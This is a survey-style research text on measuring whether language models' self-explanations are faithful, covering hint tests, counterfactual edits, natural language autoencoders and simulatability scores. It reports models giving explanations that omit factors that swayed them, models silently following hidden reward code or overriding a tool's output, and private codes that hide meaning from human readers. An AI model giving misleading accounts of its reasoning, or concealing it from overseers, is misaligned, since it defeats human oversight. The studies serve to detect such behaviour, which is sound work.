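For GPT-4o, the plain correlation between the two columns is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model also draws on the other questions. GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which barely affected its answers, and never mentioned their wealth, which had the largest effect. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which affected its answers nearly as much as the men's actions did. A correlation over a few concepts can therefore be high even when the explanations omit an influential one, so the individual effects are more informative than the score.

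The researchers also found an unexpected pattern in the individual effects. Both GPT models usually declined to choose between the men and explained that the situation was ambiguous. Without the information about wealth, they often chose the man asking for help, although the situation was just as ambiguous. Mentioning a social group had apparently made the models more cautious, probably because of safety training, and their explanations left this out.

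On 30 questions about social bias, the average faithfulness score was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The 90% intervals are far too wide to rank the models; GPT-3.5's runs from 0.42 to 1.00. Scores on 30 medical exam questions were lower, from 0.30 to 0.50. In one of these, about a patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs and never her mental state on arrival, although her mental state had a larger causal effect on Claude's answers (0.32, compared with 0.07 for vital signs).

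### Explanations that state their own test

Some explanations imply a prediction that researchers can check directly. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked Llama 2 to make a small edit to a CV it had rejected for a software job, so that it would accept the CV. The model changed a biology degree to one in computer science. The researchers then gave it the edited CV in a new conversation. In the original conversation, it might have accepted the CV only because of the earlier request. The model accepted the edited CV in the new conversation, so the explanation passed.

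They also asked models to list the words needed for a task, or to black those words out. Once the words are removed, a model should answer "unknown". No type of explanation was reliable across the five models and four tasks. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, edits worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and blacking out for Falcon 40B. Madsen and colleagues note that a model could pass by blacking out the whole text, but they did not see any do so.

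Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested the edits that ten open models, with 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, made to film reviews and sentence pairs. They measured faithfulness by the flip rate, the share of edits that change the model's own answer. The flip rate correlated with model size at 0.87 and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of size. The edits mostly stayed close to the original text, so the larger models were not simply rewriting everything.

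A high flip rate is still weak evidence that a model knows its own reasons. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would flip the answer of almost any competent model, so a large model can succeed by knowing how reviews work in general. The larger models' edits also fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence, as we would expect if the models relied on this general knowledge. Testing whether one model's edits flip another model's answers just as often would be a useful control.

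When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models identify their key reasons before editing, the edits became smaller and matched the human annotations better, but they flipped the answer less often. The prompt made the explanations more plausible but less faithful.

Atanasova and colleagues tried to turn ordinary explanations into tests of this kind by building new inputs from the stated reasons. One model's explanation was that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given just "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it predicted that the second sentence follows from the first, contradicting its explanation. The method requires explanations with a predictable form, and the researchers could build inputs for only 39–45% of the sentence pairs.

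### Leaving something out is not the same as lying

Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests treat an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. Any short text must leave out most of what happened inside a network, but the reasons it gives may still be accurate. They support this with two experiments on cases where a hint changed the answer.

In one experiment, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many chains of thought for each question and calculated the probability that at least one of $k$ samples mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability came close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at $k=16$ but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata tags or marked by black squares, extra samples barely raised the probability. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor hint as a sign that the explanations were merely incomplete. But the probability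 would reach 0.89 with 16 samples even if each sample had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint. A user normally reads one explanation, and at that rate about seven in eight explanations would not mention the professor's opinion.

The other experiment is more persuasive. They gave the model the original question without the hint, together with reasoning $c_h$ that it had written under the hint's influence but that did not name the hint. If $p_h$ is the probability of the suggested answer and $c$ the model's ordinary reasoning, the indirect effect is

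$$\text{NIE}=\mathbb E\big[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big].$$

If the suggested answer has a probability of 0.10 with the ordinary reasoning and 0.45 with the influenced reasoning, the indirect effect is 0.35. With the professor hint, the effect differed clearly from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The written reasoning therefore helped produce the answer and did not just justify it afterwards.

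This shows causal faithfulness, but a causally faithful explanation can still mislead. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write only arguments for answer B, and those arguments might then lead it to choose B. The text affected the answer, but the reader does not learn why the arguments were one-sided. As with the sentence about Clara, the omission makes the explanation false only if it is presented as complete. Hint tests measure omissions, and researchers should report them as omissions unless the explanation is presented as complete.

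### Unnatural changes and accidental mentions

Random insertions can produce sentences that nobody would write. The 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues kept only the 5% of insertions that a language model rated most natural, but one of these still placed "greyish" before "building" in a description of a man sweeping the ground. Before the insertion, the tested model gave almost all its probability to the answer that the text did not settle whether he was outdoors. Afterward, it gave 94% to the answer that he was. Its explanation did not mention "greyish", but almost no person's would either. Such a failure may be weak evidence of how the model explains its answers to ordinary text.

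Researchers can answer this objection by making changes that occur in real life. Arcuschin and colleagues added a sentence about religion to 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Across three tasks, in 83% of the cases where their method did not report a hidden bias for a given concept and model, the reason was that the model had cited the concept in its reasoning.

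Realistic changes are harder to produce than random ones. When Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the altered records described medically inconsistent patients.

A mention can also be a coincidence, since a model may repeat a fact from a CV without having used it. The best safeguard is to count how often explanations mention the same factor when it did not affect the answer, as the correlational test does. Young examined the reasoning only in cases where the hint had changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every hint, including those it ignored, would get a perfect score on the phrase-based measure.

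A stricter definition of mention also helps. Arcuschin and colleagues do not count repeating a concept from the input as a mention, but they do count dismissing it as "not a factor". Counting dismissals makes their list of hidden biases conservative, but it also means that a model counts as having disclosed its use of religion if it denies using religion when religion flips its decision.

### Causes that work together

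Most of these tests change one thing at a time, and Mayne and colleagues argue that they therefore miss how concepts combine. If a researcher changes Clara's name but not her women's rowing club, the verdict may stay the same, which would make an explanation that correctly cites gender seem wrong. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

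Mayne and colleagues compare real records that differ in up to two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain, so they don't have to write new texts. They measure whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer for the second record. Testing every combination soon requires many tests, since ten concepts already form 45 pairs.

Changing one concept at a time is still a good way to catch omissions. Although interactions between concepts can hide a real cause from this test, they can't make an irrelevant concept change the answer. So if changing gender alone reliably flips the verdict, an explanation that leaves gender out is incomplete, even if gender interacts with other concepts.

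### When strong models ignore the hints

Mayne and colleagues also argue that planted cues work only on models with weaknesses that disappear as models improve. They call this the vanishing signal problem. If hints never change a model's answers, the test has no changed answers to examine. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in which the company said it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

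The problem is partly small sample size. If a hint changes a model's answers to 2% of 500 questions, the researcher has only ten cases to examine. If the model mentions the hint in five of them, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Using more questions helps, as does measuring shifts in the probabilities of the answers, which can be large even when no answer changes.

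Hints still influenced the open models that Young tested in 2026. Averaged over the six hints, the rate at which a model switched to the suggested answer ranged from 20% to 45%, depending on the model. The more capable models were not clearly more resistant. Qwen3.5-27B answered 84.6% of the ordinary questions correctly and was the most easily influenced, while Seed-1.6-Flash answered 71.8% correctly and was among the least easily influenced.

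Gema and colleagues found that 43–58% of answers from models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters matched the user's preference. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each scenario came with cues for both sides, so a model that always took the same side would match the user's preference half the time. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position when given no cue.

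Crude hints will probably become less useful, but the factors that affect ordinary decisions do not depend on a model being easy to fool. In one moral dilemma that Mayne and colleagues studied, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which contained no hint, trick or odd word.

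## Reconstructing an activation from its description

Changing an input can show whether an explanation names what caused an answer, but text about a model's internal state, such as "the model suspects that this is a test", needs a different kind of check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. An NLA scores each description by how well a second model can rebuild the original activation from the description alone.

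### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model being explained. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token, and it writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description, and a learned linear step converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

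Training has these steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the summaries.
2. For a new activation $h$, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor produces an estimate $\hat h$ from each.
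3. The researchers adjust the reconstructor to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$.
4. They reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small squared error, and penalize it for drifting away from the style it learned in step 1.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with more activations.

The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

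where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. If guessing the average has a mean squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor has one of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The summaries in step 1 typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

FVE resembles sufficiency for highlighted words, except that the description has to preserve an activation instead of a prediction. Neither score penalizes an explanation for including too much. Highlighting the whole text gives perfect sufficiency, and a verbalizer can raise its FVE by copying the text it is supposed to describe. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description, and it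 reached an FVE of 0.64.

Sufficiency is measured with the explained model, which does not change during the test. FVE is measured with a reconstructor that trains alongside the verbalizer, so the two can come to use words with meanings that no other reader would share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training objective requires a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without step 1, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. The readable English therefore comes from the initial summaries and the style penalty, not from optimizing the FVE.

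### Known facts, hidden codes and edited descriptions

Since a high FVE doesn't guarantee a good description, the researchers first checked the descriptions in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as facts about a user that the conversation implies. The descriptions contained more of this information during later stages of training, although some gains were small. On one classification test, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions carry real information, but not that they contain anything that couldn't be inferred from the text.

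To check for hidden codes, the researchers rewrote the descriptions before the reconstructor read them. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The reconstructor therefore relied on the descriptions' meaning rather than their exact wording or order. Summarizing the descriptions or removing contradictions lowered the FVE much more, but these rewrites also remove information.

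They also edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation:

$$h\to h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},\qquad \Delta=\hat h_{\text{edited}}-\hat h_{\text{original}},$$

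where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes.

The edit might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became more common than after steering with a random vector, even though the edit did not name an answer. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

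### Reliable themes, unreliable details

One description of the rabbit rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, uses this example to illustrate confabulation. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and check them against the text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or details. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

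When the researchers described each of the last ten tokens of a text, claims that recurred across the descriptions were more likely to be true. Deleting single claims gave a weaker signal of truth. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were too noisy to identify which claims in a particular description were false.

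The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the FVE rose, even though training should gradually remove false claims if true ones help reconstruction more. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models. They found that an index combining unsupported claims with writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96.

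They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. In an example from their own training, the text says that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicates that a real name is being given, but offers Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The percentages may exaggerate how often descriptions are wrong about the model, since a claim about what the model expects next could be correct without support in the preceding text.

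### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the score depends on such details at all. The audit changes one claim in a description $z$ to a false alternative, leaves everything else alone, and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. The score $\tilde r$ is a rescaled cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations:

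$$\tilde r=\frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}},\qquad \Delta\tilde r(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c}).$$

The floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and mismatched activations, so a score of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. $z_{\neg c}$ is the description with claim $c$ flipped. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if flipping it lowers the score by more than a threshold, such as 0.05. If changing "supermarket" to "hospital" lowers a description's score from 0.84 to 0.83, the drop is 0.01, so the claim is not grounded at that threshold.

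The NLA released for Qwen-2.5-7B had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of its 1,517 specific claims were grounded. With thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10, the grounded share was 4.2% and 1.6%. Paraphrasing the descriptions preserved 89% of the score, while masking their content words preserved only 4%. The score therefore came mostly from the general subject of the descriptions and little from their particular facts.

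Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the test often misses claims that matter. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still small. The test could also miss some grounded claims because the reconstructor may recover a flipped fact from a hint elsewhere in the description. Careless edits can have the opposite effect and overstate the share. One editing model often rewrote material around the claim, which inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold, so Dingeto used a more precise model.

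The low figure is only partly due to the verbalizer. Probes applied to the same activations recovered specific facts with an accuracy of about 6% above chance, compared with about 18% for the general subject. Much of the detail was probably not in the activation, at least in a form that a simple probe could recover, so a verbalizer that included it would have fabricated it.

### Private codes

In the Qwen audit, flipping most false details made no difference. Dingeto found a different failure in small models trained on stories built from a template, where the true content of every activation is known. The table shows one description, which scored 0.94. The activation it describes came from the middle of the story, before the activity and the ending.

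| Part of the story | Truth | Description | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity (later) | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending (later) | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words, "market", "mirror" and "paint", and hardly at all on the one true word. "Paint" refers to something later in the text, which the model had not yet processed. The pair had apparently learned to use these words as signals for something else in the activation.

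Dingeto tested whether the signals were private to the verbalizer and its reconstructor by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's descriptions. In the affected parts of the stories, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Claims that were both true and grounded mostly kept their effect, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. Private codes appeared in all five runs with the standard training method.

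These results are consistent with the finding that Claude's descriptions still work after translation. If "market" stands for forest, the French word for market can stand for forest too. Paraphrasing and translation detect only codes that depend on wording, not ones like this that depend on meaning. An independent reconstructor would be a better check for the Claude NLAs. So far the clearest evidence for private codes comes from tiny models, though Dingeto found a similar pattern in Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, where 48% of the stated words were grounded but only 6% were true.

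### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction would be the wrong test even if every claim about the text were true. They distinguish between identifying an activation, which means picking it out from the others, and characterizing it, which means stating what it does in the model. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

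1. The score depends only on the distance between the original activation and the estimate.
2. To produce a good estimate, a description has to identify the activation, but it does not have to state correctly what the activation does.
3. A false account of what it does therefore scores as well as a true one if both lead to the same estimate.
4. A high score is therefore not evidence that the account is true.

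As an extreme example, suppose a hiring model has only four possible activations, all equally common, and the verbalizer and reconstructor have both learned the codebook in this table.

| What the activation encodes | Activation | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Long work experience | (1, 0) | "This is a pancake recipe." |
| No work experience | (−1, 0) | "This is a weather report." |
| A diploma | (0, 1) | "This is a chess commentary." |
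| No diploma | (0, −1) | "This is a love letter." |

The reconstructor looks up each sentence and returns the exact activation, so the error is 0 and the FVE is 1, although every description is false. But the true description "This is about work experience" leaves two opposite activations possible. Their average is (0, 0), so the reconstructor can do no better than it could without a description.

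Lek and colleagues give the general result. When activations and estimates all have length 1, the lowest possible expected error for a description $z$ is

$$2-2\,\big\lVert\mathbb{E}[h\mid z]\big\rVert.$$

A true statement that leaves the average activation unchanged therefore earns no reward, however much it rules out.

The codebook shows that completely false descriptions can get a perfect score, but the other checks would catch them. They would fail any test of known facts, and an independent reconstructor would turn "pancake recipe" into an activation for recipes. There is also good evidence that real NLAs are not arbitrary codebooks. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, added and subtracted the activations of single words, as in "king − man + woman", and gave the result to four released verbalizers. At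 the position of the word itself, the descriptions named the expected word, here "queen", 80–87% of the time, and almost never named the subtracted word. The verbalizers had trained only on ordinary activations, and there would be no reason for an arbitrary codebook to have sensible entries for new combinations.

A subtler codebook would pass all these checks. Each description could begin with a true statement about the text and end with a false one about the model, such as "The applicant has long experience, and the model is holding it against her." The first half would contain the answers to the factual questions and enough information for an independent reconstructor. If the reconstructor ignored the second half, flipping it would not worsen the reconstruction, just as flipping most true details does not in the Qwen audit. Someone would have to change the activation and observe the model's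 verdict to discover the error. Šekrst and Geld's argument is therefore strongest against claims about what an activation does, because claims about what it contains have other evidence behind them.

### How much the replies answer

The original researchers recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses, reading them for themes, and confirming important findings in another way. They never offered the score as proof. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and a separate method that traces the influence of features inside the network supported this. The descriptions also helped auditors find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model.

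Šekrst and Geld respond that this kind of confirmation is least available where it matters most, for example when a model may be hiding a goal. Some descriptions mention a suspicion of being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model differs between tests and real use, but they don't accept that anyone has shown this state to be a belief.

The steering experiments are a better reply because they change the model's state and measure the effect on its output. Šekrst and Geld accept that the reward experiment connects the state to the choice of number, but fairly suggest that the edit may act like a new instruction to the model. Applying the same steering vector at a token whose activation contains nothing about rewards would be a useful control. If odd answers became just as common, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can produce vectors that act like instructions,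 not that the original description was correct.

They propose making such tests routine. An auditor would edit a claim about what the state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the auditor should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare its behaviour with what the claim predicts. They would also report claims about content separately from claims about function, and include the error rate for checkable claims.

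Another response is to reward true statements directly. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 grade each description's accuracy and added the grade to the reward. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For an announcement about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA named Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA trained for accuracy described an academic event in a "likely university setting". It worked better to train for 500 rounds without the accuracy reward and then add it for a final 50. Accuracy improved substantially, and vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. The one clear drawback was that the descriptions mentioned artificially injected concepts less often.

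Other researchers report similar progress. A 2026 forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, describes rewarding names that exactly match the source text. In the one model tested, this made names more accurate without harming reconstruction. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, reconstruct the source text from an activation and have a separate model answer questions about that text, which a person can inspect. Lek and colleagues keep the reward unsupervised but replace the single estimate with a model of all the activations that fit a description. In the codebook example, the true statement about work experience would then earn some reward. On three models, this lowered the share of unsupported claims from 78–84% to 61–73%, still a majority, while keeping a similar amount of useful information.

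Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee more useful descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing found that, early in training, descriptions became better at revealing methods for solving maths problems. The descriptions then became worse at this, while the reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which NLAs did not help predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

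Rewards for accuracy have a more basic limit, because they apply only to claims that someone can check against the text. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiment, the judge is told to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state. Such training could correct "Berkeley" to "Cornell" but leave "the model is deciding to soften bad news" as poorly supported as before. It might even make the second claim more misleading, because readers who find the checkable details correct will be more inclined to trust the rest.

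Dingeto proposes changing the explained model instead of the verbalizer. During the model's own training, extra components learn to predict chosen facts from its activations, which helps keep those facts easy to read. An independent probe can then check the verbalizer's claims about those facts. In Pythia-160M, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and applying it to a finished model requires further training. It also confirms only that an activation contains a fact, not that the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

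## Whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model

Researchers can test an explanation by measuring whether it helps an observer predict the model's output. The observer, who may be a person or another model, makes predictions with and without the explanation, and the researchers compare the success rates. Simulatability is how well the observer predicts the output when given the explanation. This test works on any explanation the observer can read, such as a heat map, a list of concepts or a paragraph. Some other tests work on only one kind of explanation, such as deleting a word to test its importance score, or rebuilding an activation from its description to test the description.

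### Explanations that give away the answer

In the simplest version of the test, the observer reads Clara's statement and the explanation "Clara is qualified because she has eight years of directly relevant experience", then predicts the verdict. The prediction will be right, but only because the explanation contains the verdict, a problem called label leakage. Leaving out "Clara is qualified" would hardly help, since the rest points to the same verdict.

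Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time on a commonsense quiz and 97% of the time on sentence pairs. They do not consider leakage a fault, because a good reason for an answer usually points to it. Their score, LAS, measures what an explanation adds when leakage is held fixed:

1. The observer predicts the model's output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together.
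2. If the explanation alone was enough for a correct prediction, the example goes into the leaking group ($k=1$). Otherwise it goes into the non-leaking group ($k=0$).
3. The researchers calculate the average gain from adding the explanation to the input, separately for each group.
4. LAS is the plain average of the two gains, so the larger group does not dominate.

If $x_i$ is an input, $\hat e_i$ the explanation, $\hat y_i$ the model's output and $n_k$ the number of examples in group $k$, then

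$$\text{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group }k}\big(\mathbf 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbf 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\big),\qquad \text{LAS}=\tfrac12(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1),$$

where $\mathbf 1[\hat y_i\mid\cdot]$ is 1 if the observer predicts correctly from the information after the bar, and 0 otherwise. The table applies this to 100 invented hiring verdicts.

| Group | Verdicts | Correct from the statement alone | Correct with the explanation | Gain |
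|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 | 80 | +0.30 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 14 | 12 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 92 | +0.22 |

LAS is (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 0.10, less than half the raw gain of 0.22. Explanations that did not reveal the verdict made the observer slightly worse at predicting the model.

Adjusting for leakage made a large difference. Hase and colleagues used a small language model, T5, as the observer. On the quiz, T5's accuracy was 92.3% with explanations from a model that wrote them after choosing its answers, and 90.1% with human explanations. But the model's explanations had a leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score of −1.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations. Crowdworkers' ratings of explanations did not follow LAS either. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

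Because both groups have equal weight, if 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half the score. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) notes that frequent leakage can make the adjustment ineffective. On the sentence pairs, the two best models scored 4.3 and 6.7, with margins of error above 4 points. T5 was also an imperfect substitute for a human observer. When three of the researchers acted as the observer for 600 examples, the gains for individual examples correlated with T5's at only 0.29.

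### Predicting answers to new questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) instead had the observer predict the model's answers to related questions, a test they call counterfactual simulatability. This removes most of the leakage, because an explanation of one answer seldom contains the answer to another question. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, an observer will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If the model then says that penguins cannot fly, its answer is correct, but its explanation misled the observer.

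In their method, language models write up to ten follow-up questions for each explanation. The observer decides which answer the explanation implies, and discards the questions for which it implies none. If $C^*$ is the set of remaining questions, $h(x')$ the answer the observer expects and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf 1[h(x')=o_{x'}],\qquad \text{generality}=1-\text{average similarity of two questions in }C^*.$$

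Suppose an explanation implies answers to five of ten follow-up questions, and the model gives four of those five answers. The explanation's precision is 0.80. If the average similarity between the five questions is 0.4, its generality is 0.6. "All birds can fly" is more general than "eagles have strong wings" because it implies answers to a more varied set of questions.

Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77–84% on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had a correlation of only 0.01 with precision, although the raters' agreement with one another was 0.39, so people could not tell from an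 explanation's plausibility whether it would mislead them.

Some of these failures may have nothing to do with the explanation. Suppose a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, and the follow-up question is whether pigs can. An observer who knows that pigs are omnivores will predict yes. A model that wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores will answer no, which is still consistent with its explanation. Chen and colleagues instructed observers to rely on human knowledge for such facts, because checking the model's assumptions for every question would take too long. Their precision score therefore partly measures whether the model's factual assumptions match the observer's.

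Free-text outputs, such as summaries, are also hard to predict because many different ones could fit the model's explanation. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), the observer infers a set of possible outputs, and a prediction succeeds if the actual output is in the set. The set has to be much smaller than the full range of outputs, or predictions from vague explanations would always succeed.

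Precision also has no baseline, so an observer might have predicted the same answers without the explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) subtracted the observer's success without the explanation from its success with it, and applied the same test to feature attributions and free-text explanations. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage, and tested explanations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-5-mini as the observer.

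| Explanation given to the observer | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in points |
|---|---|
| Most important word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Top-ranked evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Fluency did not help. Chains of thought helped the observer most, but this is less impressive than it looks because they contain a lot of information about the passage. When the observer used Llama-3-8B's chains of thought to predict other models' answers, the gain averaged 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. Roughly three quarters of the gain was therefore not specific to Llama.

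### How much self-explanations improve predictions

Mayne and colleagues designed their measure for current models and dealt with several of these problems at once. Because the real records they pair differ in at most two features, the observer needs little outside knowledge. The observer sees the original record, the model's answer and the new record, and predicts the new answer with and without the model's explanation. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

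$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If the observer's accuracy is 0.70 without explanations and 0.79 with them, NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so explanations removed 30% of the observer's errors. A score of 1 means perfect predictions with explanations, and a negative score means explanations made the predictions less accurate.

The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records about patients, employees, incomes or bank customers, and the seventh contains moral dilemmas. Five other language models acted as observers. All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows six of these models.

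| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

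NSG rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. The average also varied widely by task. It was 42.8% on the diabetes records but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

Even perfect explanations could not have produced an NSG of 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. An observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have had an NSG of 77.8%. The NSG with the model's explanations was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the gap from 100%.

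Some of the gain came from correcting observers' tendency to predict changes that didn't occur. When the two records had the same answer, observers without the explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17–39% of cases, depending on the observer. The explanation reduced this to 12–20%. An explanation could have this effect just by making the model sound sure of its answer. A useful control would be to tell observers how often answers change and then measure how much explanations still improve their predictions.

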